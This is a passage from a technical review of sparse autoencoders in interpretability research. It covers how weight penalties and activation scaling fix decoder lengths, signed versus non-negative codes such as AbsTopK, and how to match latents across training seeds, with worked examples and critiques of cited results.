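A squared weight penalty, often called L2 regularisation or weight decay, adds a small multiple of every squared weight to the loss. For a latent with encoder vector w and decoder vector d, the penalty is proportional to ||w||² + ||d||². Multiplying the encoder vector by c and dividing the decoder vector by c turns it into

c²||w||² + ||d||²/c²

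The derivative with respect to c is zero when c⁴ = ||d||²/||w||², or c² = ||d||/||w||. Substituting this value makes both terms equal to ||w|| · ||d||, so the encoder and decoder vectors both have length √(||w|| · ||d||).

Doubling the decoder vector of the small SAE's first latent and halving its encoder vector gives them lengths of 2 and 0.625, so the penalty is 2² + 0.625² ≈ 4.39. The penalty is lowest, at 2.5, when c makes both lengths about 1.12. Minimizing this penalty is a third way to fix the length, and *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* relies on it. If the loss also contains an L1 penalty, that term pushes the coefficients down, so the decoder vector ends up longer than the encoder vector.

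Besides setting their lengths, the weight penalty pulls each latent's encoder and decoder vectors toward the same direction. Once the lengths have balanced, the penalty is 2 · ||w|| · ||d||, which no rescaling can reduce. The inner product w · d equals ||w|| · ||d|| times the cosine between the two vectors, so if w · d = 1, the penalty is 2 divided by the cosine. For the first latent, the cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the encoder vector turned to point along the decoder vector, with w · d still 1, the penalty would drop to 2.

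When w · d = 1, adding d to the activation raises an active latent's coefficient by exactly 1. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) imposes this constraint on every latent. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this cut dead latents to near zero, from about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. It also made the dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Rescaling leaves w · d unchanged, so the constraint can't fix the length of d, and the paper uses the weighted L1 penalty for that.

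When the decoder vectors are held at length 1, their share of a weight penalty is constant, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder vectors. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested this combination in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They first trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using three seeds. They counted a latent as shared between two seeds if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other seed, with absolute cosines above 0.7.

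With unit-length decoder vectors and an encoder that started as a copy of the decoder, 1.74% of latents were shared. Adding the squared weight penalty raised this to 22.5% of live latents. Without the length constraint and the matched start, the penalty raised the share only from 0% to 2.9%. Jedryszek and Crook changed those two settings together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Jedryszek and Crook then trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. The weight penalty raised the share of living latents that recurred across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But with k = 40, all 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty, and only 1,699 were alive with it. By these figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes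 from ending up with a smaller dictionary, but they didn't test this by training an SAE with about 1,700 latents from the start.

Jedryszek and Crook tested steering by adding 5 times a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream and asking a language model to judge whether the text moved towards the latent's concept. Every decoder vector had length 1, so every added vector had length 5. The success rate was 6.3% without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it. However, the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which an automated system found no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower it to 8.0%.

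### The scale of the activations

The length of a typical activation varies between models and between layers. This affects all the latents of an SAE at once, and constraining the length of the decoder vectors doesn't correct for it. If all the activations double in length and the coefficients double with them, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same penalty weight λ has half its former influence. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't change at all, so there λ has a quarter of its former influence.

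The usual solution is to multiply the whole dataset by one constant. Anthropic chooses the constant so that activations have an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in each activation. If n is 4,096, the target is 64, so activations with an average length of 128 would be halved. He and colleagues use the same rule for Llama Scope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also normalise their data, and found that their default settings then carried over quite reliably to other models and layers. One of those settings is the width of the narrow window around each threshold in which it receives a training signal, and a width of 0.001 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data.

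Scaling every activation by the same constant preserves their relative lengths, and the trainer can undo the scaling afterwards by adjusting the SAE's weights. Dividing each activation by its own length makes them all equally long, and no fixed adjustment of the weights can restore the original lengths.

A milder option is to normalise the loss for each token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one SAE on activations from several layers and divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation. Suppose two activations have lengths 10 and 100, and the SAE misses each by a tenth of its length. Their squared errors are 1 and 100, so the second dominates an ordinary loss. After the division, each contributes 0.01.

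### Scoring by angle instead of length

Even with a well-scaled dataset, an ordinary encoder tends to give long activations higher scores, because the inner product grows with their length. An activation of length 100 that has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a unit-length encoder vector scores 10, while one of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores 8.

Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this is the wrong measure for most current language models. These models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, which removes most of the information about its length. When they swapped the directions of random pairs of activations, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

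Their alternative keeps the encoder vectors at unit length and scores each latent by

||x||^a · cos(x, w)

plus a constant, with an overall multiplier that training also adjusts. Here x is the activation after subtracting the SAE's fixed vector b. Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary inner product, and a = 0 gives the cosine alone. Training chooses a, either once for the whole SAE or separately for each latent.

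When all latents shared one exponent, it converged to a ≈ 0.26 on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-8B. At that value, the short activation in the example scores about 1.46 and the long one 0.33, so the order reverses. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from a = 0 in both cases, which may have helped keep the values low. Fixing a at 0 didn't work, because the decoder still has to rebuild each activation at its full length and needs some information about that length.

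The new score hardly changed reconstruction quality: both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance. But it greatly improved probing, which tests how well the single best latent can classify texts by a known concept. With separate exponents, average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.7% to 81.3%. Naihin and Stambler attribute most of this gain to latents that the standard SAE never learned. About 56,000 of the standard SAE's roughly 64,000 live latents had no counterpart in the new SAE, and 86% of their activity fell on the longest quarter of activations.

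About a fifth of latents in both kinds of SAE passed an automated interpretability test, so the unmatched ones may track something the eight tasks don't cover. The new score's advantage also varies by task and model. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, the gain on Gemma 2 2B was only 3.4 percentage points, and the new score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use an older kind of normalisation.

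### What can be compared between two SAEs

Suppose three SAEs have learned the same latent. SAE A has unit-length decoder vectors. SAE B's decoder vectors can have any length. SAE C also has unit-length decoder vectors, but its trainer halved all the activations before training.

| Quantity | SAE A | SAE B | SAE C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector d | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Decoder length | 1 | 2 | 1 |
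| Coefficient f | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unit direction d/‖d‖ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Contribution f · d | (1.14, 1.52) | (1.14, 1.52) | (0.57, 0.76) |
| Contribution in original units | (1.14, 1.52) | (1.14, 1.52) | (1.14, 1.52) |

The unit directions agree, and so do the contributions once SAE C's are doubled to undo the scaling of its inputs. The raw coefficients and decoder lengths depend on the conventions. SAEs B and C have the same coefficient, although it represents contributions of different sizes. SAEs are therefore best compared by their unit directions and by their contributions in the units of the original activations. A small gap between contributions may still come from training, since an L1 penalty shrinks them and TopK doesn't.

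The released weights may not follow the convention described in a paper, so it is safer to compute the lengths from the weights. He and colleagues describe converting Llama Scope's decoder vectors to unit length after training. But in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) measured 40 decoder vectors in one of the released SAEs and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. In Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, all 14 vectors they checked had length 1. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports lengths of 0.45 to 0.74 in the ReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M released with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs.

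These differences matter for steering, where researchers often report only the coefficient. Adding 5 times a decoder vector shifts the activation by 4.35 if the vector's length is 0.87, and by 10.7 if it is 2.14. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore ask researchers to record decoder lengths, input normalisation and how they convert a steering coefficient into a change in the activation. Presa and Oliveira divide each decoder vector by its length before steering, so their coefficient equals the length of the shift.

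## Whether two opposite directions are one feature or two

Two non-negative latents that point in opposite directions can do the work of one latent whose coefficient may be negative. Let u be the inner product of an activation with the first latent's encoder vector, leaving out constants, and let the second latent have the opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Then

ReLU(u) · d + ReLU(−u) · (−d) = u · d

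Let d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose one latent adds ReLU(u) · d and a second adds ReLU(−u) · (−d). If u = 1.5, the first latent adds (0.9, 1.2) and the second adds nothing. If u = −2, the first adds nothing and the second adds 2 · (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6). A single latent with direction d and signed coefficient u would add the same vectors. Since ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|, the L1 penalty is also the same, and only one member of the pair is active at a time. The pair requires only one extra dictionary entry.

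Flipping the signed latent replaces d with −d and u with −u. In the two-latent version, the same flip swaps the two latents, so the ambiguity is in their order rather than in a sign.

Whether the sign is a convention or part of a feature's meaning depends on the model of features. Sentiment is plausibly a quantity that can go either way from neutral, in which case the feature is the whole axis and the choice of which end to call positive is a convention. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is either absent or present to some degree, so zero means absence and the opposite direction means either nothing or something else. Reconstruction alone can't distinguish these views, because one signed feature and two non-negative features in opposite directions can produce exactly the same reconstruction. But non-negative latents don't have to lie on the same axis, so it is informative to measure how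 often a trained SAE places two of them in opposite directions.

### Opposite pairs in non-negative dictionaries

Some latents come in opposite pairs, mostly those that are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) compares each latent with every other latent, multiplies the cosine between their encoder vectors by the cosine between their decoder vectors, and takes the highest product as the latent's score. Two cosines of −0.97, for example, give 0.94. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9, and many have a partner with a nearly opposite decoder vector. The paper concludes that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line.

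According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the best non-negative SAE uses two opposite latents for a variable that is active more than half the time and one latent otherwise, at least when the sparsity penalty is weak. Simulations confirmed the threshold. An example shows how it can arise. Suppose a variable is 0 on 30% of inputs, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. A single latent that counts up from 0 has an average coefficient of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the SAE's fixed vector b supplies the value 1 instead, one latent can add 1 when the variable is 2 and an opposite latent can subtract 1 when it is 0, for a total average coefficient of only 0.6. For a variable that is 0 on 70% of inputs, 1 on 20% and 2 on 10%, the average coefficient is 0.4 with a single latent and 0.8 with the pair, so one latent is better. The second latent in such a pair detects that the variable is below its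 usual value, which is different from detecting the opposite of the property.

Opposite directions can also belong to two unrelated features. In superposition, a network that reads out features through a ReLU can put two of them at opposite ends of one axis, because each feature gives the other a negative score, which the ReLU sets to zero. They interfere only when both are present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE trained on a toy network of this kind, in which features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998. If the sign was ignored, one latent was the best match for both. It was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The paper calls this "superposition geometry faithfully compressed", but a non-negative latent that points towards feature 1 can't help rebuild feature 8, so counting both features as recovered overstates what the SAE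 recovered.

### The case for signed codes

In Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, the argument is that non-negativity is an extra restriction that sparsity doesn't require. They start from classical sparse coding, which looks for the code z that minimises

½||x − Dz − b||² + λR(z)

where D holds the decoder vectors and R penalises codes that are not sparse. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method. It takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, then replaces the result u with the code z that minimises ½||z − u||² + λR(z), a compromise between staying close to u and being sparse. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, u is simply the inner product of each decoder vector with x − b. Zhu and colleagues stop after this one step and let training adjust the vectors and constants, which turns the calculation into an SAE encoder.

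Each penalty R then produces a familiar activation function:

- An L1 penalty on non-negative codes gives a ReLU that first subtracts λ. With λ = 0.2, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7.
- A penalty on the number of active latents, again with non-negative codes, gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). With λ = 0.2 the threshold is about 0.63, so 0.9 stays at 0.9.
- A limit of k active latents on non-negative codes gives TopK.
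- The same limit without the non-negativity condition gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, along with their signs.

For the values 0.9, 1.9 and −1.5 from the small SAE, TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.9 and 1.9, whereas AbsTopK keeps 1.9 and −1.5. The derivation shows that sparsity and non-negativity are separate choices, but not which choice suits the features of a language model.

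To illustrate a two-ended feature, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK latent had a positive coefficient on "man" and a negative one on "woman". A non-negative SAE would either need two latents for this feature or capture only one end of it.

Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. On six SAEBench tests run on every layer, AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it says AbsTopK outperforms across the entire suite. Their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference use the more accurate phrase "best or near-best". AbsTopK won on all eight layers in two tests that delete latents. One checks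 whether deletion stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting someone's profession. The other checks whether deletion disturbs only the intended classifier. The scores have no error bars, and some of the winning margins are only 0.01.

Steering gave smaller differences. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with an AbsTopK latent raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK, 79.1 for JumpReLU and 80.6 for the difference in means. AbsTopK scored higher on safety than the difference in means at one of the four layers tested and slightly lower at the other three, while preserving general knowledge about equally well. This is a good result for a method that learns its directions without labels, but it is weaker evidence about sign because the non-negative SAEs were only one to three points behind.

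### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues give a different reason to prefer signed codes: they may make independent runs agree more closely. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes after one signed permutation, which reorders the latents and may flip the signs of some.

They prove that low reconstruction error guarantees such agreement under three further conditions:

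- The latents must appear in sufficiently varied combinations, so that no two are always active together, for example.
- For each set of active latents, the coefficients must vary freely enough to fill a region of the space.
- If one takes all the latents active on either of two inputs, any code that uses only those latents must have about the same length as its reconstruction.

An opposite pair breaks the length condition. A code with coefficient 1 on both d and −d has length √2, but its reconstruction is zero. The condition also fails if one input uses d and another uses −d, even if no input uses both. The theorem therefore does not cover non-negative SAEs that learn such pairs, while a signed SAE can replace each pair with one latent.

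After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This revealed that their original condition on the coefficients was too weak, so they strengthened it and repaired the proof.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, using several seeds. One synthetic dataset used 4,096 true directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions, and another used directions that formed clusters. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision model. They paired the latents of two runs one to one and measured dictionary similarity as the average absolute cosine. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one.

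| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic, random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic, clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| Synthetic, clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
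| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |

The synthetic data favour the signed model, so the results are less decisive than they look. Nelson and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so about half were negative. A non-negative SAE would need 8,192 latents to represent both directions of 4,096 axes, but the one they tested had only 4,096. Its low similarity may therefore be mostly due to having too few latents. The test would have been fairer with non-negative coefficients or a TopK SAE twice the size.

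The advantage is smaller on real activations, which are more informative. Dictionary similarity rose by 0.06 on Pythia-160M and by 0.026 on DINOv2. On Pythia-160M, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents, and 0.631 means roughly 31. On DINOv2 the overlap hardly changed. The gains in similarity may be slightly understated, because an absolute cosine counts TopK latents that point in opposite directions as matches, even though they detect different things.

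However, reconstruction got worse on both real models, by about 7% and 8%. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' results, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that training differences may be why. Their SAEBench results for Pythia-160M also contradict Zhu and colleagues'. In the two deletion tests that AbsTopK had always won, it scored 0.330 against TopK's 0.381, and 0.031 against 0.043. Nelson and colleagues note that deleting a latent sets it to zero, which clearly means "absent" only in a non-negative code; in a signed code for man and woman, zero is the midpoint between them.

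They then added two things to AbsTopK: a training penalty that encourages the length condition, and an encoder that refines its code over five steps. With both, two runs on the random synthetic data agreed almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same combination had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs, 0.148, but also the lowest similarity, 0.797. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low similarity to the difficulty of training.

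### What the two ends of a signed latent mean

AbsTopK both allows negative coefficients and changes how the SAE selects its active latents, so its results don't isolate the effect of sign. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) instead added signs to a Gated SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Each latent has one decoder vector and is inactive in a range around zero. Its coefficient is positive above that range and negative below it.

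They trained these SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared them with ordinary Gated SAEs that had twice as many latents. With 64 latents active on average, the variance explained by the signed SAEs ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower. Full-width signed SAEs failed badly on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, where training was stable only when the thresholds of dead latents were reset.

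The comparison also helps clarify the conflicting AbsTopK results. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance, an ordinary Gated SAE 71%, and a full-width signed Gated SAE 74%. So a signed code can reconstruct real activations better or worse than a non-negative one, depending on the rest of the SAE. AbsTopK used a different kind of encoder, which may account for part of the gap.

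Wieciech and colleagues then tested whether the two ends of a latent mean opposite things. They sampled 150 signed latents that were active in both directions, and gave two AI judges 12 text excerpts for each end, without revealing which end was which. The judges described each end and then classified the relation between them. They agreed that the ends were coherent opposites in only 2 of 135 cases, and in none of the random pairings used as a control. They classified the ends as unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings (65%), AbsTopK latents (59%) and nearly opposite pairs of latents from an ordinary Gated SAE (63%). One of the exceptions had concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plurals at the other.

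The audit has limited power to detect opposites. Both judges found both ends at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the latents, and their agreement was moderate. When both sets of excerpts came from the same end of one latent, the judges recognised a relation only 75% of the time. Even so, clear opposites like "man" and "woman" can't be common in these SAEs, and the non-negative pairs did no better.

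Signed latents did better in a second experiment. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to values ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive and recorded how the probability of every next token changed. Their score is 1 if the two extremes have exactly mirrored effects and −1 if they have the same effect. Signed latents averaged 0.83, but only 0.52 for the attention output of SmolLM3-3B. Opposite vectors do not automatically have mirrored effects. Adding and subtracting a random vector of the same size scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because both changes damaged the output in similar ways. The two latents of a nearly opposite Gated pair, used as the two directions, scored between −0.38 and −0.71.

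A signed latent can therefore work as a two-way control even when nobody can name what its two ends have in common. Wieciech and colleagues point out that nothing in training rewards pairs that make sense to people. The SAE saves capacity by putting two features on one latent if they are rarely active together and point in roughly opposite directions. For two equally common features with cosine c that are never active together, the best shared direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing, features with a cosine of −0.8 lose 10%, and features at right angles lose half. An SAE with too few latents may combine features despite such a loss.

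### When signed latents save parameters

A signed latent needs a few extra parameters, such as a second threshold, but saves a decoder vector for each opposite pair it replaces. Wieciech and colleagues calculate when this saving outweighs the extra parameters. Suppose there are N features and a fraction p of them belong to exactly opposite pairs. A non-negative SAE needs N latents. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the pN/2 pairs and one for each of the remaining (1 − p)N features, for a total of N(1 − p/2).

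If activations have n entries, a non-negative latent has about n parameters, because the encoder in this design reuses the decoder vector. The signed version adds three. It is smaller overall when

(1 − p/2)(n + 3) < n, or p > 6/(n + 3)

For n = 2,048, the break-even point is about 0.29%. (An appendix to the paper gives the numerator as 2 because of an algebra mistake.) With N = 32,768 and p = 10%, the signed SAE needs about 31,130 latents and has 4.9% fewer parameters. A simpler version, which uses the same threshold and scale for both ends, adds only one parameter per latent and breaks even at about 0.10%. Wieciech and colleagues recommend this version because it reconstructed activations just as well.

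The threshold is low because three numbers are few compared with 2,048, but the calculation doesn't show how many features form opposite pairs. Wieciech and colleagues measured how many signed latents were active in both directions often enough to analyse, and found between 3.9% and 77%, depending on the model, the site and the number of latents. They warn that this isn't an estimate of p, since unrelated features can share a latent. The SAE's design also has a large effect. On the MLP output and residual stream of both models, practically every AbsTopK latent was active in both directions. A latent that is active in both directions is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself has a two-ended feature.

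### Where non-negative dictionaries put antonyms

If antonyms were the two ends of an axis, a non-negative SAE should learn opposite latents for them. The Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B generally don't. For 20 antonym pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", the average cosine between their latents at layers 10 and 20 is close to that of random pairs. Latents that do point in opposite directions are rarely related in meaning. The most opposite pair at layer 10, with a cosine of −0.99, is a latent for "Great" in titles and one for questions about measurements. These meanings come from automated labels, which can be wrong, but labeling errors probably don't explain why so few antonyms have opposite latents.

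An SAE may have two latents at right angles for a pair of antonyms because antonyms have a lot in common. Both "happy" and "sad" describe emotions and appear in similar sentences. Suppose the shared part is s = (1, 0) and the part that distinguishes them is v = (0, 1). Then "happy" is s + v = (1, 1) and "sad" is s − v = (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. Subtracting "sad" from "happy" removes the shared part and leaves (0, 2), which lies along the axis from sad to happy. A difference in means can therefore find a single two-ended axis even where an SAE has two separate latents.

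Reversing a non-negative latent's decoder vector also doesn't reliably produce the antonym. In a steering test on Gemma 2 2B's answers to "How are you?", adding the "sad" vector made 8 of 20 replies sad, but subtracting the "happy" vector made only 2 sad and left 15 neutral. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates a text description from a latent's decoder vector, gives examples in which the reversed vector has a related meaning rather than the opposite one. One latent's description changed from "recent events and time" to "dates and years", and another's from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

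### What each choice means for comparison

With signed codes, d and −d are the same feature. A comparison should ignore the sign of the direction, but when it flips a direction, it must also flip the signs of the coefficients and swap any descriptions of the two ends. If "man" was the positive end of a latent before the flip, it is the negative end afterwards.

With non-negative codes, d and −d are different detectors. If the closest match to a latent's axis in the second dictionary is a latent that points the opposite way, the true counterpart may be elsewhere in that dictionary or missing from it. If each dictionary contains both directions, there should be two matches, each between latents that point the same way.

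To compare a signed dictionary with a non-negative one, a researcher can first split each signed latent into two non-negative latents. A latent with direction d and coefficient f becomes one with direction d and coefficient ReLU(f) and another with direction −d and coefficient ReLU(−f). A signed dictionary of 4,096 latents then has 8,192 entries, minus any that are never active, and the researcher can compare them with the other dictionary's entries using the ordinary cosine.

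## Matching features between two training runs

Two SAEs trained from different seeds store their latents in unrelated orders, so latent 17 in one run has no special connection with latent 17 in the other. To find out whether the runs learned the same features, a researcher first has to decide which latents to compare. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide every decoder vector by its length, so that differences in scale disappear.
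2. Take the inner product of each vector from the first run with each vector from the second. All the vectors now have length 1, so these are cosine similarities. Two dictionaries of K latents give a K × K table.
3. Choose partners. Under best-match, each latent in the first run takes the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and makes the total similarity as large as possible.
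4. Average the similarities of the matched pairs, or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.7.

Best-match and one-to-one matching give different results when two latents have the same closest match. Suppose the first run has latents A and B, and the second has C and D. A has a similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.2 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.3 with D. Best-match pairs both A and B with C, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching must give them different partners, and the best assignment pairs A with C and B with D, for an average of 0.6. Best-match also depends on which run's latents are being matched. Matching C and D to their closest latents in the first run gives an average of 0.6.

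Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually agree on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same similarity under both rules, and that the exceptions were those whose nearest neighbour had been matched to another latent. One-to-one matching needs much more computation, because the standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of latents. For 131,072 latents, the table of similarities has 17 billion entries, and EleutherAI reported that matching the latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

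### A score borrowed from independent component analysis

The procedure leaves open whether to keep the sign of the cosine. Song and colleagues dropped it in the score they proposed in *Position*, and they kept the same score in the published version of that work, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They call it the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with K latents each, it is

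PW-MCC(A, B) = max_π (1/K) Σ_i |a_i · b_π(i)| / (||a_i|| · ||b_π(i)||)

where π is a one-to-one matching that pairs latent i of A with latent π(i) of B. Taking the maximum over matchings deals with order, dividing by the lengths deals with scale, and the absolute value deals with sign.

The score comes from independent component analysis (ICA), where researchers use it to check whether a method has recovered known sources. Ignoring the sign makes sense there because ICA leaves it undetermined, but latents in a non-negative SAE do have a sign.

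### An example where the sign changes the match

Suppose one run learned a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and another learned b₁ = (−1, 0) and b₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | −0.6 | 0.96 |

With absolute cosine, the algorithm pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, which averages 0.98. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ would average 0.70. With plain cosine, the first pairing averages −0.02 and the second averages 0.10, so the algorithm chooses the second.

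If the codes are signed, 0.98 is the right answer. Comparing the codes then requires flipping b₁'s coefficients along with its direction. On an input where a₁ has coefficient 2, b₁ has coefficient −2, and both contribute (2, 0). Flipping only b₁'s direction would change its contribution to (−2, 0). Flipping neither leaves the contributions correct, but the two sets of coefficients have a correlation of −1, which looks like complete disagreement.

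With non-negative codes, the score of 0.98 for a₁ and b₁ is misleading. If each encoder vector points the same way as its decoder vector, a₁ is active when the first coordinate is positive and b₁ when it is negative. The two are therefore never active on the same input, and only a₂ has a good counterpart.

Matching by plain cosine doesn't show this well either, because it breaks up the good pair to avoid the similarity of −1. One fix is to replace negative similarities with zero before matching. The totals are then 0.96 for the first pairing and 0.8 for the second, so a₂ stays matched with b₂ and a₁ gets a similarity of 0, meaning it has no counterpart. In a large dictionary the problem is less serious, because a₁ would have thousands of other candidates with similarities near zero.

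Absolute cosine can also produce ties. If both dictionaries contain d and −d, all four absolute cosines are 1. The algorithm may pair d with d or with −d, since both pairings total 2. The average is correct either way, but a researcher who then compares the paired latents' activations or descriptions could be comparing opposites. Plain cosine avoids the tie because the pairings total 2 and −2.

### What chance alone would give

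Even unrelated dictionaries produce matches with positive similarity, because each latent has so many candidates. Random cosines in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the largest of K draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean. The best match among K random directions therefore has a cosine of about

√(2 ln K / d)

Absolute cosine lets each candidate match with either sign, which effectively doubles the number of candidates, so ln K becomes ln 2K. For K = 4,096 and d = 768, this raises the estimated chance level from 0.147 to 0.153. The formula slightly overestimates at this size, and the true averages are closer to 0.13 and 0.14. Dropping the sign therefore barely raises the chance level in a space this large, and a threshold of 0.7 is far above it.

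An early blog post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, gives an exact version. If F(x) is the probability that one random cosine is below x, the best of K is below x with probability F(x)^K. The post compares SAEs of different sizes trained on a 128-neuron layer of a small language model. It matched each of 1,024 latents in one SAE to the most similar of 8,192 in another, and the similarities clustered near 0.3 and near 1. The lower cluster had almost exactly the same shape as the distribution for random vectors, so those latents had no real counterpart. The upper cluster contained more than 90% of the latents in a 256-latent dictionary, but fewer than 25% of those in a 4,096-latent one.

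Comparing a matching score with chance can change its interpretation. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 latents on 128-dimensional layers of networks that solve differential equations. One-to-one matching across seeds gave average cosines of 0.265 to 0.270, but two random dictionaries of the same size gave 0.255, so the learned directions hardly reproduced at all.

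The latents' activations did seem to reproduce across seeds. On average, each latent's activations correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with those of its match in another seed. Patil and colleagues explain that the activity of these layers fills only about three to five dimensions, which lets many different sets of directions produce the same codes. But they give no chance level for the correlations. With 512 candidates and so few dimensions, fairly high correlations may be easy to get by chance.

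### Which studies keep the sign

Most studies that match non-negative SAEs keep the sign. Paulo and Belrose match by plain cosine, as do Patil and colleagues. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) do too. Song and colleagues use the absolute value, as do Nelson and colleagues, whose AbsTopK SAEs have signed codes. Jedryszek and Crook also use the absolute value. They require the encoder vectors to match too, but this doesn't exclude opposite latents, because an exactly opposite pair has a cosine of −1 for both encoder and decoder.

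None of these studies scores the same SAEs under both rules, so nobody has directly measured how much the absolute value adds. It probably adds little for Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the latents in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with absolute cosines of at least 0.58 (83% of the total) averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. These averages come from only 20 pairs per group, but an average of 8.3 would be unlikely if many of the close pairs pointed in opposite directions. Opposite pairs also occur mostly among very frequent latents, and only 33 of about 16,000 matched pairs were active on at least 3% of tokens.

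The absolute value could matter more in their synthetic tests. In the simplest one, each activation combined three of 16 true directions in eight dimensions, with coefficients drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half were negative. TopK SAEs with 16 latents matched the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs.

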